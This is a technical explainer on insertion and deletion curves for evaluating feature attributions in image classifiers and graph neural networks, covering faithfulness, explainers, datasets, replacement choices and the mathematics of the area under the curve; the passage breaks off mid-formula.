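# Insertion and deletion curves for testing feature attributions, from images to graphs

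## Attributions, faithfulness and graph neural networks

Insertion and deletion curves test feature attributions, which explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to it. To draw a curve, a tester adds or removes parts of the input, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how the output changes. The method took its usual form in work on image classifiers, where the parts are pixels. Researchers have since applied it to graph neural networks, where the parts are nodes, edges and node features.

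Suppose a trained network classifies a molecule as mutagenic, meaning that it causes mutations in DNA. The molecule is represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A second program, the explainer, scores each bond for its part in that prediction. The highest scores fall on a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, attached to a carbon ring. Nitro groups on carbon rings are a known cause of mutagenicity, so these scores would satisfy a chemist, but the network may have relied on something else, such as the ring alone or a pattern that chemists have no name for. The scores are right only if the nitro group moved the network's output, and the chemist's approval is not evidence that it did.

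In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues describe an attribution as an assignment of credit to each feature of one input. An explainer is any method that produces attributions. An insertion or deletion curve uses only the ranking of the features from highest score to lowest. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for two bonds therefore give the same curve as scores of 0.51 and 0.50, as long as the order of the bonds is the same.

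A ranking also assumes that each part has its own importance, which can fail in graphs. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes an edge that matters only when another path forms a cycle with it. The edge and the path each matter little alone, and a single score per edge can't show that they matter together.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard account of what makes an explanation right comes from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people or, in a benchmark, matches what an annotator marked as the reason.

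An explanation can have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text classifier that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the system would do better at their task because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier works.

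Work on images had run into the same problem a little earlier. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the paper that gave insertion and deletion curves their usual form, uses the example of a photograph of a car driving on a road. A common way to grade an explanation was to check it against a box that a person had drawn around the car. But if the classifier recognises cars by the road underneath them, an explainer that correctly highlights the road gets a bad grade, and one that wrongly highlights the car gets a good one. This happens because the box marks where the object is, which may not be what the classifier used. The same problem arises with a classifier that detects cows by the grass.

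Asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could do this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject human-provided labels as a standard, because the labels reflect what people think the model *should* do, and an explainer must also work when the model is wrong.

Graphs seemed to offer a way around this, because researchers can construct graph tasks in which the correct reason is known in advance. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks. They restricted their main comparison to the best tenth of their trained models, all of which scored above 95 per cent, and for one task they took high accuracy as a sign that the models had learned the intended rule. This inference has some merit, because a network that gets nearly every case right on a carefully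 balanced dataset can use fewer shortcuts.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, describe two remaining problems with annotated reasons. Several different rationales can produce the same correct label, and a trained network may have captured only one of them, or a different one altogether. On some benchmarks, a trivial explanation, such as a random node or edge, can also recover the annotated answer. They built a better generator of synthetic graphs, designed to avoid these problems. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, drop annotated reasons entirely, arguing that an explanation has to reflect the model's behaviour whether or not that behaviour agrees with the labels.

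The remaining option is to change the input and measure how the model's output changes. If an attribution ranks the nitro group's bonds highest, removing them should change the output more than removing other bonds. Jacovi and Goldberg call tests of this kind erasure. Insertion and deletion curves apply erasure step by step down the whole ranking, while the fidelity scores common in graph research usually apply it at a single cutoff. Erasure also assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg list without endorsing. An edge that matters only as part of a cycle violates it.

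Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever turn up, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather have a graded measure than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. A curve does at least return a number, though whether the number tracks faithfulness is a separate question. (The word itself needs some care. When Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues measure "faithfulness", they damage the training data and check whether the accuracy of the attributions falls along with the accuracy of the model, which is a different property.)

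### How a graph neural network computes its output

A graph carries information in its node features and its edges. The node feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature; for a molecule, a row might record which element the atom is. The edge set $E$ lists which nodes are connected. Many papers write it as an adjacency matrix $A$, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. Software usually stores an undirected edge, such as a chemical bond, as two arcs, one in each direction, because information flows both ways along it. An explainer can therefore give different scores to the two directions of one bond.

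A graph neural network, or GNN, keeps a vector of numbers for each node, called its state. The state starts out as the node's row of $X$, and each layer of the network revises it using the states of the node's neighbours. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write one layer as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_{(u,v)\in E}\big[\,c_{uv}\,\psi(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)})\,\big]\Big)$$

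The function $\psi$ turns the state of a neighbour $u$ (and, in some networks, the state of the receiving node $v$ as well) into a message. The coefficient $c_{uv}$ scales that message. The aggregator AGG, usually a sum, combines the scaled messages arriving at $v$ into one vector, and $\phi$ combines this vector with the old state of $v$ to give the new one. With $L$ layers, information can travel at most $L$ edges.

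Three architectures recur in the literature on graph explanations, and for testing purposes they differ mainly in the coefficient. A convenient example is the nitrogen atom of the nitro group, which has three neighbours, two oxygens and a ring carbon.

- In a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the aggregator is a sum and every coefficient is 1. The nitrogen receives all three messages at full strength.
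- In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the coefficient is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because a GCN also connects each node to itself. The nitrogen has $\tilde d = 4$, each oxygen has 2 and the ring carbon has 4. The oxygens' messages therefore arrive scaled by about 0.35 and the carbon's by 0.25.
- In a graph attention network (GAT), the network computes a learned score for each arc and passes the scores through a softmax, so that the coefficients on the messages entering a node are positive and sum to 1. GATv2, a later revision, changes how the network computes the score and keeps the softmax.

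A coefficient in a GIN is thus the same whatever else is in the graph. In a GCN it depends on how many other edges the two end nodes have, and in a GAT on the receiving node's other neighbours. Deleting one of the nitrogen's bonds can therefore change how strongly a GCN or a GAT weights the remaining bonds, which complicates any test that deletes edges.

How the model uses the final node states depends on the task. For node prediction, such as guessing one person's interests in a social network, it uses the final state of that node. Only nodes and edges whose messages can reach the node affect the prediction, and Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph. Edge prediction, such as guessing whether a link exists between two nodes, uses the final states of both. Graph prediction, as with the mutagenic molecule, needs an extra step called a readout, which pools the final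 states of all the nodes into one vector. An edge outside a node's computation graph therefore cannot affect that node's prediction, but it can still affect a prediction about the whole graph.

### The explainers

Two common explainers use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input value changes. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies by the difference between the two, so that the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input. The baseline has to be chosen, and Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use a graph with the same connections but with every node and edge marked "unspecified". Di Mauro and colleagues instead put an adjustable gate on each edge and integrate as the gates open, which gives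 each edge a score.

Other explainers learn a mask. Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer learns a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, and optionally a second mask over node features, so that the masked graph still gives the original prediction while a penalty keeps the mask small. It learns new masks for each prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small network across many graphs to predict which edges matter from the states of their end nodes, and can then explain a new graph without retraining. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduced GraphMask, which also trains across a dataset but decides separately for each edge in each layer whether the prediction needs its message, and replaces the messages it does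 not need with a learned baseline.

The last two explainers score larger structures. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches through connected subgraphs and rates each by an approximate Shapley value. This measure from game theory averages how much the output changes when the subgraph joins various combinations of nearby nodes. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduces GNN-LRP, which traces the output back through the layers and scores walks, the sequences of edges along which information passed. A curve over nodes or edges needs a ranking of them, which neither method supplies directly. The explainer's output has to be converted into a ranking first, so the curve tests the conversion along with the explainer.

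An experiment by Schlichtkrull and colleagues shows how a learned mask can preserve a prediction and still misrepresent the model. They used star-shaped graphs with coloured edges and a network that had to determine whether one given colour outnumbered another. A network that compares two counts needs all the edges of both colours, so a faithful attribution should mark them all. GNNExplainer marked only 16.8 per cent of them, though everything it marked was correct. A single edge of the winning colour is enough to keep the answer the same, and the size penalty favours removing the rest. Integrated Gradients found 93.5 per cent of the relevant edges but also marked some irrelevant ones, and GraphMask found all of them. It is a toy task, and GraphMask is the team's own method, but the mechanism behind GNNExplainer's omissions does not depend on either fact.

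### The datasets

Luo and colleagues made the synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs by attaching one of two five-node shapes, a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring, to a random base graph. The task is to identify which shape is present. They report 800 graphs in their text but 1,000 in their table of statistics. The usual ground truth is the whole attached shape. But the house contains a triangle and the ring does not, so a network could in principle tell the classes apart by the triangle alone. An explainer faithful to that network would rank the house's other three edges low and so score worse against this ground truth.

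The Benzene task is to predict whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and the ground truth for attributions is the atoms of the ring. Agarwal and colleagues distribute a version with 12,000 molecules. Many molecules contain more than one benzene ring, and Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, who used the task earlier, accept any one of the rings, or all of them, as a correct answer.

MUTAG, the source of molecules like the one described at the start, is the most awkward of the three, partly because the name refers to more than one dataset. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish MUTAG, which goes back to a 1991 chemistry paper, from Mutagenicity, which goes back to another from 2005. Luo and colleagues use a "MUTAG" with 4,337 molecules, the size of Mutagenicity, while Agarwal and colleagues use one with 1,768. Results under the same name may therefore come from different molecules.

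Researchers also disagree about the ground truth for MUTAG. *XGNN* (2020), a paper on explaining what a GNN has learned about a whole class, states that MUTAG has no ground truth for explanations. Luo and colleagues take the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the ground truth and leave out the carbon rings, because rings are common in both mutagenic and harmless molecules. Agarwal and colleagues count the ring together with its attached group. The choice affects which explanation method scores better. In one molecule that Luo and colleagues display, GNNExplainer picked out the carbon rings and part of a nitro group, while PGExplainer picked out both nitro groups, and they count this as a success for PGExplainer. Under Agarwal and colleagues' annotation, the rings would have earned credit. Neither annotation records whether the network being explained responded to the rings.

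## How insertion and deletion curves are computed on images

The procedure goes back to pixel-flipping, a 2015 test introduced with a new explainer called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides a network's output score among the units of its last layer, then passes the shares back layer by layer to the pixels. LRP's developers ran the test on handwritten digits, inverting the highest-scoring pixels first and tracking the fall in the network's score for the digit. Inverting a pixel is an easy way to remove it in these images, because nearly every pixel is either black or white and so has only one other value to take. Some of the pixels that matter most in a "3" are blank ones on the left, because a stroke there would make the digit an "8".

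Pixels in a photograph have no such opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore generalised the test to what they call region perturbation. They sort the regions of an image from most to least relevant according to the explainer, then overwrite them one at a time, each a block of 9 by 9 pixels, with random values. After each replacement they run the classifier again. Their summary number is the "area over the perturbation curve",

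$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score for the class, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. The sum adds up how far the output has fallen, so a high value is good. A measure of this kind is a deletion area, the area under the curve of output *change*. The deletion AUC that RISE later made standard is the area under the output itself, and there a low value is good.

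Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. They replaced only the first 100 regions, which cover 15.7 per cent of an image, because they cared only about the order of the highly relevant regions. They repeated the random replacement ten times and included a random ordering as a baseline. LRP had the largest area on all three collections. Sensitivity maps, which rank pixels by the size of the gradient, did worse than the random ordering on one of them. This was the test's first use on photographs, and all five researchers who designed it had also worked on LRP.

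Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used removal to find explanations rather than to evaluate them. In their "deletion game", an algorithm searches for the smallest part of an image whose removal makes the class score drop sharply. In their "preservation game", it searches for the smallest part that keeps the score high when the rest is removed. They also found that removal can raise a score. When they blurred a box around a truck's back bumper, which another explanation method had highlighted, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Petsiuk and colleagues cite this work as the motivation for their two metrics, which apply the same two tests to a complete ranking of the pixels.

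### The RISE explainer

RISE is the name of an explainer, and its paper introduced the two metrics alongside it. The explainer generates thousands of random masks, multiplies the image by each one so that some areas dim towards zero, and records the probability $p_i$ that the classifier gives the class under the $i$-th mask. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{p_1 M_1(\lambda) + p_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + p_K M_K(\lambda)}{K\,\bar{M}}$$

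where $K$ is the number of masks, $M_i(\lambda)$ is the value of the $i$-th mask at that pixel (1 if the pixel is fully visible, 0 if it is black), and $\bar{M}$ is the average mask value. A pixel scores highly if the classifier tends to stay confident when that pixel is visible. Each mask starts as a random 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, which the program enlarges smoothly to the size of the image and shifts by a random amount.

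The metrics require none of this and can be applied to a ranking from any explainer. The published code keeps the explainer and the metrics in separate notebooks. However, RISE and the deletion metric both set pixels to zero, RISE to gather its evidence and the metric to test the ranking, which may give RISE some advantage over explainers that work differently.

### The algorithm

Both metrics need one score per pixel, but many explainers give one for each of the three colour channels. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) adds the three scores with their signs, while *FRInGe* (2026) takes the largest absolute value. A strongly negative score marks a pixel as evidence against the class, and taking absolute values moves that pixel to the top of the ranking, where removing it may raise the output. DEEL-AI, in the documentation for its Xplique software library, tells users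 not to take absolute values for this reason.

Some explainers also produce a map much coarser than the image. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes a version in which each cell of the map covers a square of the image, and the tester removes the whole square at once. The ranked unit, which the tester ranks and removes as one piece, is then a patch instead of a pixel.

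The deletion curve takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the original image, fix the class to be explained (usually the one the model ranks highest), and record its probability $h_0$.
2. Sort the pixels from highest score to lowest.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels to the replacement value, which is zero in RISE, run the model again, and record the new probability of the same class.
4. Repeat the third step until no original pixels are left. This gives the probabilities $h_1, \dots, h_n$.
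5. Plot each $h_i$ against the fraction of pixels removed, $i/n$, and compute the area under the curve.

The class has to stay fixed because the model may assign a damaged image to a different class. High confidence in that class would be irrelevant to the original prediction.

The insertion curve uses the same ranking and the same class but starts with a blurred copy of the image. At each step, the tester copies the next $N$ pixels from the original into the blurred copy, until the two are identical. Here $h_0$ is the probability for the fully blurred image and $h_n$ is the probability for the original.

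In both cases the area comes from the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

The first and last points count half as much as the others in the area under the curve (AUC). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses these weights in its formal restatement of RISE's insertion score. A good attribution has a low deletion AUC, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion AUC, because the probability rises early. The tester then averages the areas over many images.

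The batch size $N$ is a compromise between detail and computing time. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time would take more than 50,000 runs of the model for a single curve. Removing them in batches of 224 takes 225 runs. Computing time was already a concern for Samek and colleagues, whose experiments took about 36 hours for every two configurations on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

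The procedure can use model outputs other than class probabilities. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies it to models that draw boxes around objects. Its curve plots the similarity between the original detection and the model's output on the damaged image.

### An example with four patches

Suppose an image consists of four patches and the model simply adds up their contributions. With every patch removed, the probability of the class is 0.10. Patch A adds 0.40, patch B 0.30, patch C 0.15 and patch D 0.05, so the complete image gets 1.00. (Real classifiers are not additive, but the arithmetic is easier to follow this way.)

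An explainer that ranks the patches correctly puts them in the order A, B, C, D. Deleting A lowers the output from 1.00 to 0.60, then deleting B lowers it to 0.30, and so on. Inserting A into the blank image raises the output from 0.10 to 0.50. An explainer that reverses this order starts with D, which hardly affects the output.

| Ranking | Curve | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | AUC |
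|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Deletion | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C, D | Insertion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| D, C, B, A | Deletion | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| D, C, B, A | Insertion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

For the correct ranking, the deletion AUC is 0.40, the average of the four trapezoids' mean heights (0.80, 0.45, 0.225 and 0.125). Reversing the ranking swaps the insertion and deletion AUCs, because deleting patches in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the opposite order.

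The example also shows how much the integration method can matter when there are few steps. InterpretDL, another library, takes the plain mean of the recorded probabilities instead of using the trapezoid rule. For the correct ranking, this gives a deletion score of 0.43 and an insertion score of 0.67. AOPC also weights all the points equally, so it gives 0.57, whereas subtracting the trapezoid AUC from the original output of 1.00 gives a deletion area of 0.60. These gaps shrink as the number of steps grows. Scores from different formulas are not comparable when the curve has only a handful of points, as is often the case when the ranked units are the bonds of a small molecule.

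### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A classifier expects a full grid of pixels, so removed pixels have to be replaced with something. Petsiuk and colleagues list several options: setting the pixels to zero or another constant grey, blurring them, or cropping the image. They chose a constant for deletion and a blur for insertion, and give a separate reason for each.

Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred copy of the image because inserting pixels into a plain grey canvas can create false evidence. If the first pixels happen to form an oval, the classifier may assign a high probability to "balloon" even though the original picture contains no balloon. A blurred canvas has little fine detail of its own, and its colours are similar to those of the inserted pixels, so their edges are less sharp. Petsiuk and colleagues add that blurring gives higher insertion scores for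 every explainer. This is a weaker argument, since a rise shared by all the explainers doesn't help tell them apart.

For deletion, the concern was the opposite, that blurring removes too little. A good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from the surrounding pixels and the rough colours that survive the blur, so its output would hardly change even if the region was important. Replacing the region with a constant value removes the information completely.

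The two reasons aren't entirely consistent. Blacking out pixels also creates sharp edges, which could add false evidence in deletion as much as in insertion, yet RISE still uses it for deletion. Fong and Vedaldi had already seen an example of this problem when they let an algorithm learn which pixels to replace with a constant colour. One of its masks drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky and left alone the pole it was supposed to delete. Gomez and colleagues later found that blurred images stay closer than masked ones to ordinary photographs in the network's internal representation.

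With two replacement values, the curves also no longer share their endpoints. RISE's deletion curve ends at a blank image, while its insertion curve starts from a blurred one that still shows the rough layout of the scene. The exact swap in the four-patch example requires the same replacement for both curves, so RISE's two scores carry partly different information.

Later researchers have often kept the protocol and changed the filling:

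- *FRInGe* uses a blur for both curves. It also rescales the probabilities so that the original image counts as 1 and the fully blurred one as 0.
- *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses the average colour of the dataset for both, with 100 steps.
- *Learn to Rank* (2026) computes its scores with black, average-colour and blurred replacements and reports the mean of the three.
- InterpretDL's documentation describes zeroing pixels out and starting insertion from a zero image, but its code fills with mid-grey in both cases. It takes 20 steps by default.

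A pixel value of zero is ambiguous because many programs rescale pixel values before the model receives them. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, black is −1 and zero is mid-grey.

Deletion scores also differ in whether a high or low area is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the *least* relevant pixels first and stops at 90 per cent. A good ranking then keeps the probability high for as long as possible, so a high area is better. RISE uses the opposite convention, and applying it to these scores would reverse the ranking of the explainers.

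How much the choice of filling matters seems to vary. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) subtracted the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC for three explainers on one image classifier, filling the missing pixels with noise, zeros and blur in turn. The best explainer scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, but it stayed ahead of the other two. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the same two explainers had the best deletion results with every filling, but which of them came first depended on the filling.

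### The published results

Petsiuk and colleagues tested four explainers on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used two classifiers, ResNet50 and the older VGG16, and explained the top predicted class for each image. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, so it is the only one of the four that needs access to the network's internals. The sliding-window method covers one 64-by-64 square at a time and records the drop in output. LIME divides the image into small segments, switches off random sets of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

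| Explainer | ResNet50 deletion (low is good) | ResNet50 insertion (high is good) | VGG16 deletion (low is good) | VGG16 insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

The explainers rank in the same order in all four columns, with RISE first. As with LRP three years earlier, the designers of the new test had also developed the top-ranked explainer. On VGG16, RISE beats LIME by 0.05 on insertion but by only 0.0034 on deletion, and RISE's deletion score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs with different random masks. The table has no random ranking like the one Samek and colleagues included, so it doesn't show how far any of these scores is from chance.

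The insertion scores in the table are better for ResNet50, but every deletion score is better for VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless remark that the values are better for ResNet50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. VGG16's deletion scores may be better because a deletion curve starts at the model's original probability, so a less confident model can have a smaller area without a better ranking. Gomez and colleagues describe a version in which the tester divides each curve by its highest value before computing the area, which would remove much of this effect. The algorithm in the RISE paper does not include this step.

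These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the protocol is still in use. When Møller and colleagues compared nine explainers in 2026, they followed RISE in setting deleted pixels to zero and starting insertion from a blurred image. RISE's insertion AUC minus deletion AUC averaged 0.422 over four classifiers, compared with 0.494 for their own explainer, Ra-NEM, which they trained to do well on these curves. RISE still came first on VGG16.

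## What the area under the curve rewards

Published scores don't show what a ranking has to get right to score best. To work that out, it helps to write both curves in terms of a single function. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ ranked units. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the model's output for the fixed class when the units in $S$ keep their original values and all the others are set to the replacement value. The original output is $v(N)$, and the output for a fully blank input is $v(\varnothing)$.

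*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses functions of this kind to describe 26 explanation methods, including RISE. Such a function has the form of a cooperative game, with the units as players and the output as the joint payoff of those taking part. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) points out that explainers and the tests of explainers both depend on removing features. Each replacement value gives a different $v$. Unless stated otherwise, both curves below use the same $v$, whereas RISE's two curves use different ones.

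### One function, read in two directions

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked units. After $k$ steps the insertion curve is at $v(T_k)$ and the deletion curve is at $v(N \setminus T_k)$. With the trapezoid rule, the two areas are

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{v(\varnothing)+v(N)}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} v(T_k)\right], \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{v(\varnothing)+v(N)}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} v(N\setminus T_k)\right]$$

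The endpoints are the same for every ranking, so only the intermediate values can distinguish explainers. For a molecule with 20 bonds, $v$ has over a million values, and the two curves together use only 40 of them.

Reversing a ranking always swaps its insertion and deletion AUCs, as in the four-patch example. Deleting the first $k$ units of the reversed ranking leaves $T_{n-k}$, so its deletion curve is the original insertion curve read from right to left. The two curves therefore have the same area.

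Inserting the most relevant units first is the reverse of deleting the least relevant first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) abbreviates the two removal orders as MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first). RISE's deletion test uses MoRF, and its insertion test is LeRF in reverse.

An explainer can do well in one test and less well in the other. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) ranked the words of 170 film-review sentences for a sentiment classifier, dropping the missing words in both tests. It compared LRP with PredDiff, which scores a word by how much the output changes without it. LRP had the better deletion area (0.14 against 0.42, where lower is better), but PredDiff had the better insertion area (6.62 against 6.49). The areas exceed 1 because the outputs were logits, the classifier's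 raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Adding the least relevant words first gave 0.14 and 0.42 again, because it produces the same partial sentences as deletion, in reverse order. On a second set of reviews, LRP was ahead in both tests.

Møller and colleagues state that, with the same filling, the insertion AUC equals one minus the deletion AUC, but their deletion curve differs from RISE's. The identity fails for RISE's curve in the four-patch example, where the insertion AUC is 0.70 and the deletion AUC is 0.40. Møller and colleagues describe removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but their formula keeps the top $n-i$ units after $i$ removals, so the least important units go first. They also plot one minus the output. Their deletion AUC is therefore one minus an insertion AUC by construction, and the identity does not describe what happens when the *most* important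 units go first.

The identity is not quite exact even for their own curve. They average over steps 1 to $n$ and leave out step 0, which creates a discrepancy of $(v(N)-v(\varnothing))/n$. This is negligible for 50,000 pixels but 0.225 for the four patches.

### Only the order counts

The two formulas use an explainer's scores only to determine the sets $T_k$, so doubling every score, adding a constant to each or cubing them all does not change the area. Squaring them might change it, because a large negative score would move to the top of the ranking.

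A good AUC therefore isn't evidence that the scores' numerical values are correct. For instance, Integrated Gradients scores add up to the total change in output, but this property doesn't count toward the AUC. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes two tests that do depend on the values. Explanation infidelity squares the difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of units and correlates each group's total score with the resulting drop in output.

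Tied scores are a practical problem. If a learned mask gives forty edges a score of zero, the tester's tie-breaking rule determines the order in which those edges are removed from the graph, so the area partly measures that rule.

On a single input, the choice between the trapezoid rule, a plain sum and a mean doesn't change which ranking scores better. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that the trapezoid area and the plain sum of the curve's points differ by the same amount for every ranking of an input. Taking the mean instead shrinks the gap between two rankings by a factor of $n/(n+1)$. For the four patches, the correct and reversed rankings are 0.30 apart with the trapezoid rule and 0.24 apart with the mean. The formula may, however, affect comparisons averaged over graphs of different sizes, because this factor varies from graph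 to graph.

### When one ranking is best

Suppose the model adds up separate contributions, so that $v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} c_i$. A unit at rank $r$ is present in $n-r$ of the intermediate insertion sets and in the final point, which has half weight. Writing $c_{(r)}$ for the contribution of the unit at rank $r$,

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = v(\varnothing) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\left(n-r+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)c_{(r)}$$

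In the insertion curve, units lower in the ranking get less weight. If a unit sits directly above one with a larger contribution, swapping the two raises the area by the difference between their contributions, divided by $n$. Repeating such swaps sorts the units from largest contribution to smallest, so this order has the highest insertion AUC. In the deletion curve the weight is $r-\tfrac{1}{2}$, which grows down the ranking, so the same swaps lower the area and sorting by contribution is best there too.

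Adding the two formulas gives $\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} + \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{del}} = v(\varnothing) + v(N)$. For an additive model, the second curve is redundant.

Probabilities are rarely additive, even when the evidence behind them is. Hama and colleagues extend the result to any increasing function of an additive function, which covers logistic regression. Their proof also swaps the units at neighbouring ranks $r$ and $r+1$. The swap changes the insertion curve only at the point where $r$ units are present, and that point is higher when the unit with the larger contribution is among them. However, the insertion and deletion areas no longer have a fixed sum.

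Møller and colleagues give a weaker condition, which they call monotonicity. Under this condition, the set of $k$ units that gives the highest output always contains the highest-output set of $k-1$ units. A single ranking then produces all of these sets, and its insertion curve is as high as possible at every point. Despite the name, the output doesn't have to rise with every added unit. For deletion, the sets that give the lowest output must be nested instead.

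*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traces the flaws of pixel-flipping and related metrics to the assumption that features are decoupled. A ranking can be best at every size without full decoupling if the best sets are nested, but Møller and colleagues concede that their nesting condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

A single ranking can't always give the best set of atoms at every size. Suppose atom $p$ alone gives an output of 0.6, and adding just $q$ or just $r$ doesn't change it. Suppose also that $q$ and $r$ give 0.1 separately and 0.9 together, and that all three atoms give 1.0. The best single atom is $p$, but the best pair is $q$ and $r$, so a ranking that starts with $p$ can't have the best pair as its first two atoms. With a blank output of 0.1, putting $p$ first gives an insertion AUC of 0.583, while putting $q$ and $r$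 first gives 0.517. A user who chose the ranking with the higher AUC would therefore get the wrong two-atom explanation.

### Redundant units and units that work only together

Two small models show what each curve misses when contributions are not additive. Both have four units, of which $a$ and $b$ are relevant and $c$ and $d$ are not. In the first, either relevant unit is enough to raise $v$ from 0.1 to 1, so $v = 0.1 + 0.9\max(a,b)$, where a letter equals 1 if its unit is present and 0 if not. In the second, both are necessary, so $v = 0.1 + 0.9\min(a,b)$.

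| Ranking | Either is enough: insertion AUC | Either is enough: deletion AUC | Both necessary: insertion AUC | Both necessary: deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a,b,c,d$ | 0.8875 | 0.4375 | 0.6625 | 0.2125 |
| $a,c,b,d$ | 0.8875 | 0.6625 | 0.4375 | 0.2125 |
| $a,c,d,b$ | 0.8875 | 0.8875 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

When either unit is enough, the insertion curve reaches 1.0 as soon as $a$ is inserted, so an explainer could rank $b$ last and still have a perfect insertion score. The mistake shows up only in the deletion curve, which stays at 1.0 until both units are gone. When both units are necessary, removing $a$ is enough to bring the output down, so the deletion AUC is the same wherever $b$ is ranked. The insertion curve does depend on $b$'s rank, because it can't rise until $b$ is inserted.

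Hama and colleagues prove a general result behind this pattern. For a group of units $u$, let $\Delta_u$ be what the group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. For a pair,

$$\Delta_{\{a,b\}} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

which is −0.9 in the first model and +0.9 in the second. With the trapezoid rule, their result becomes

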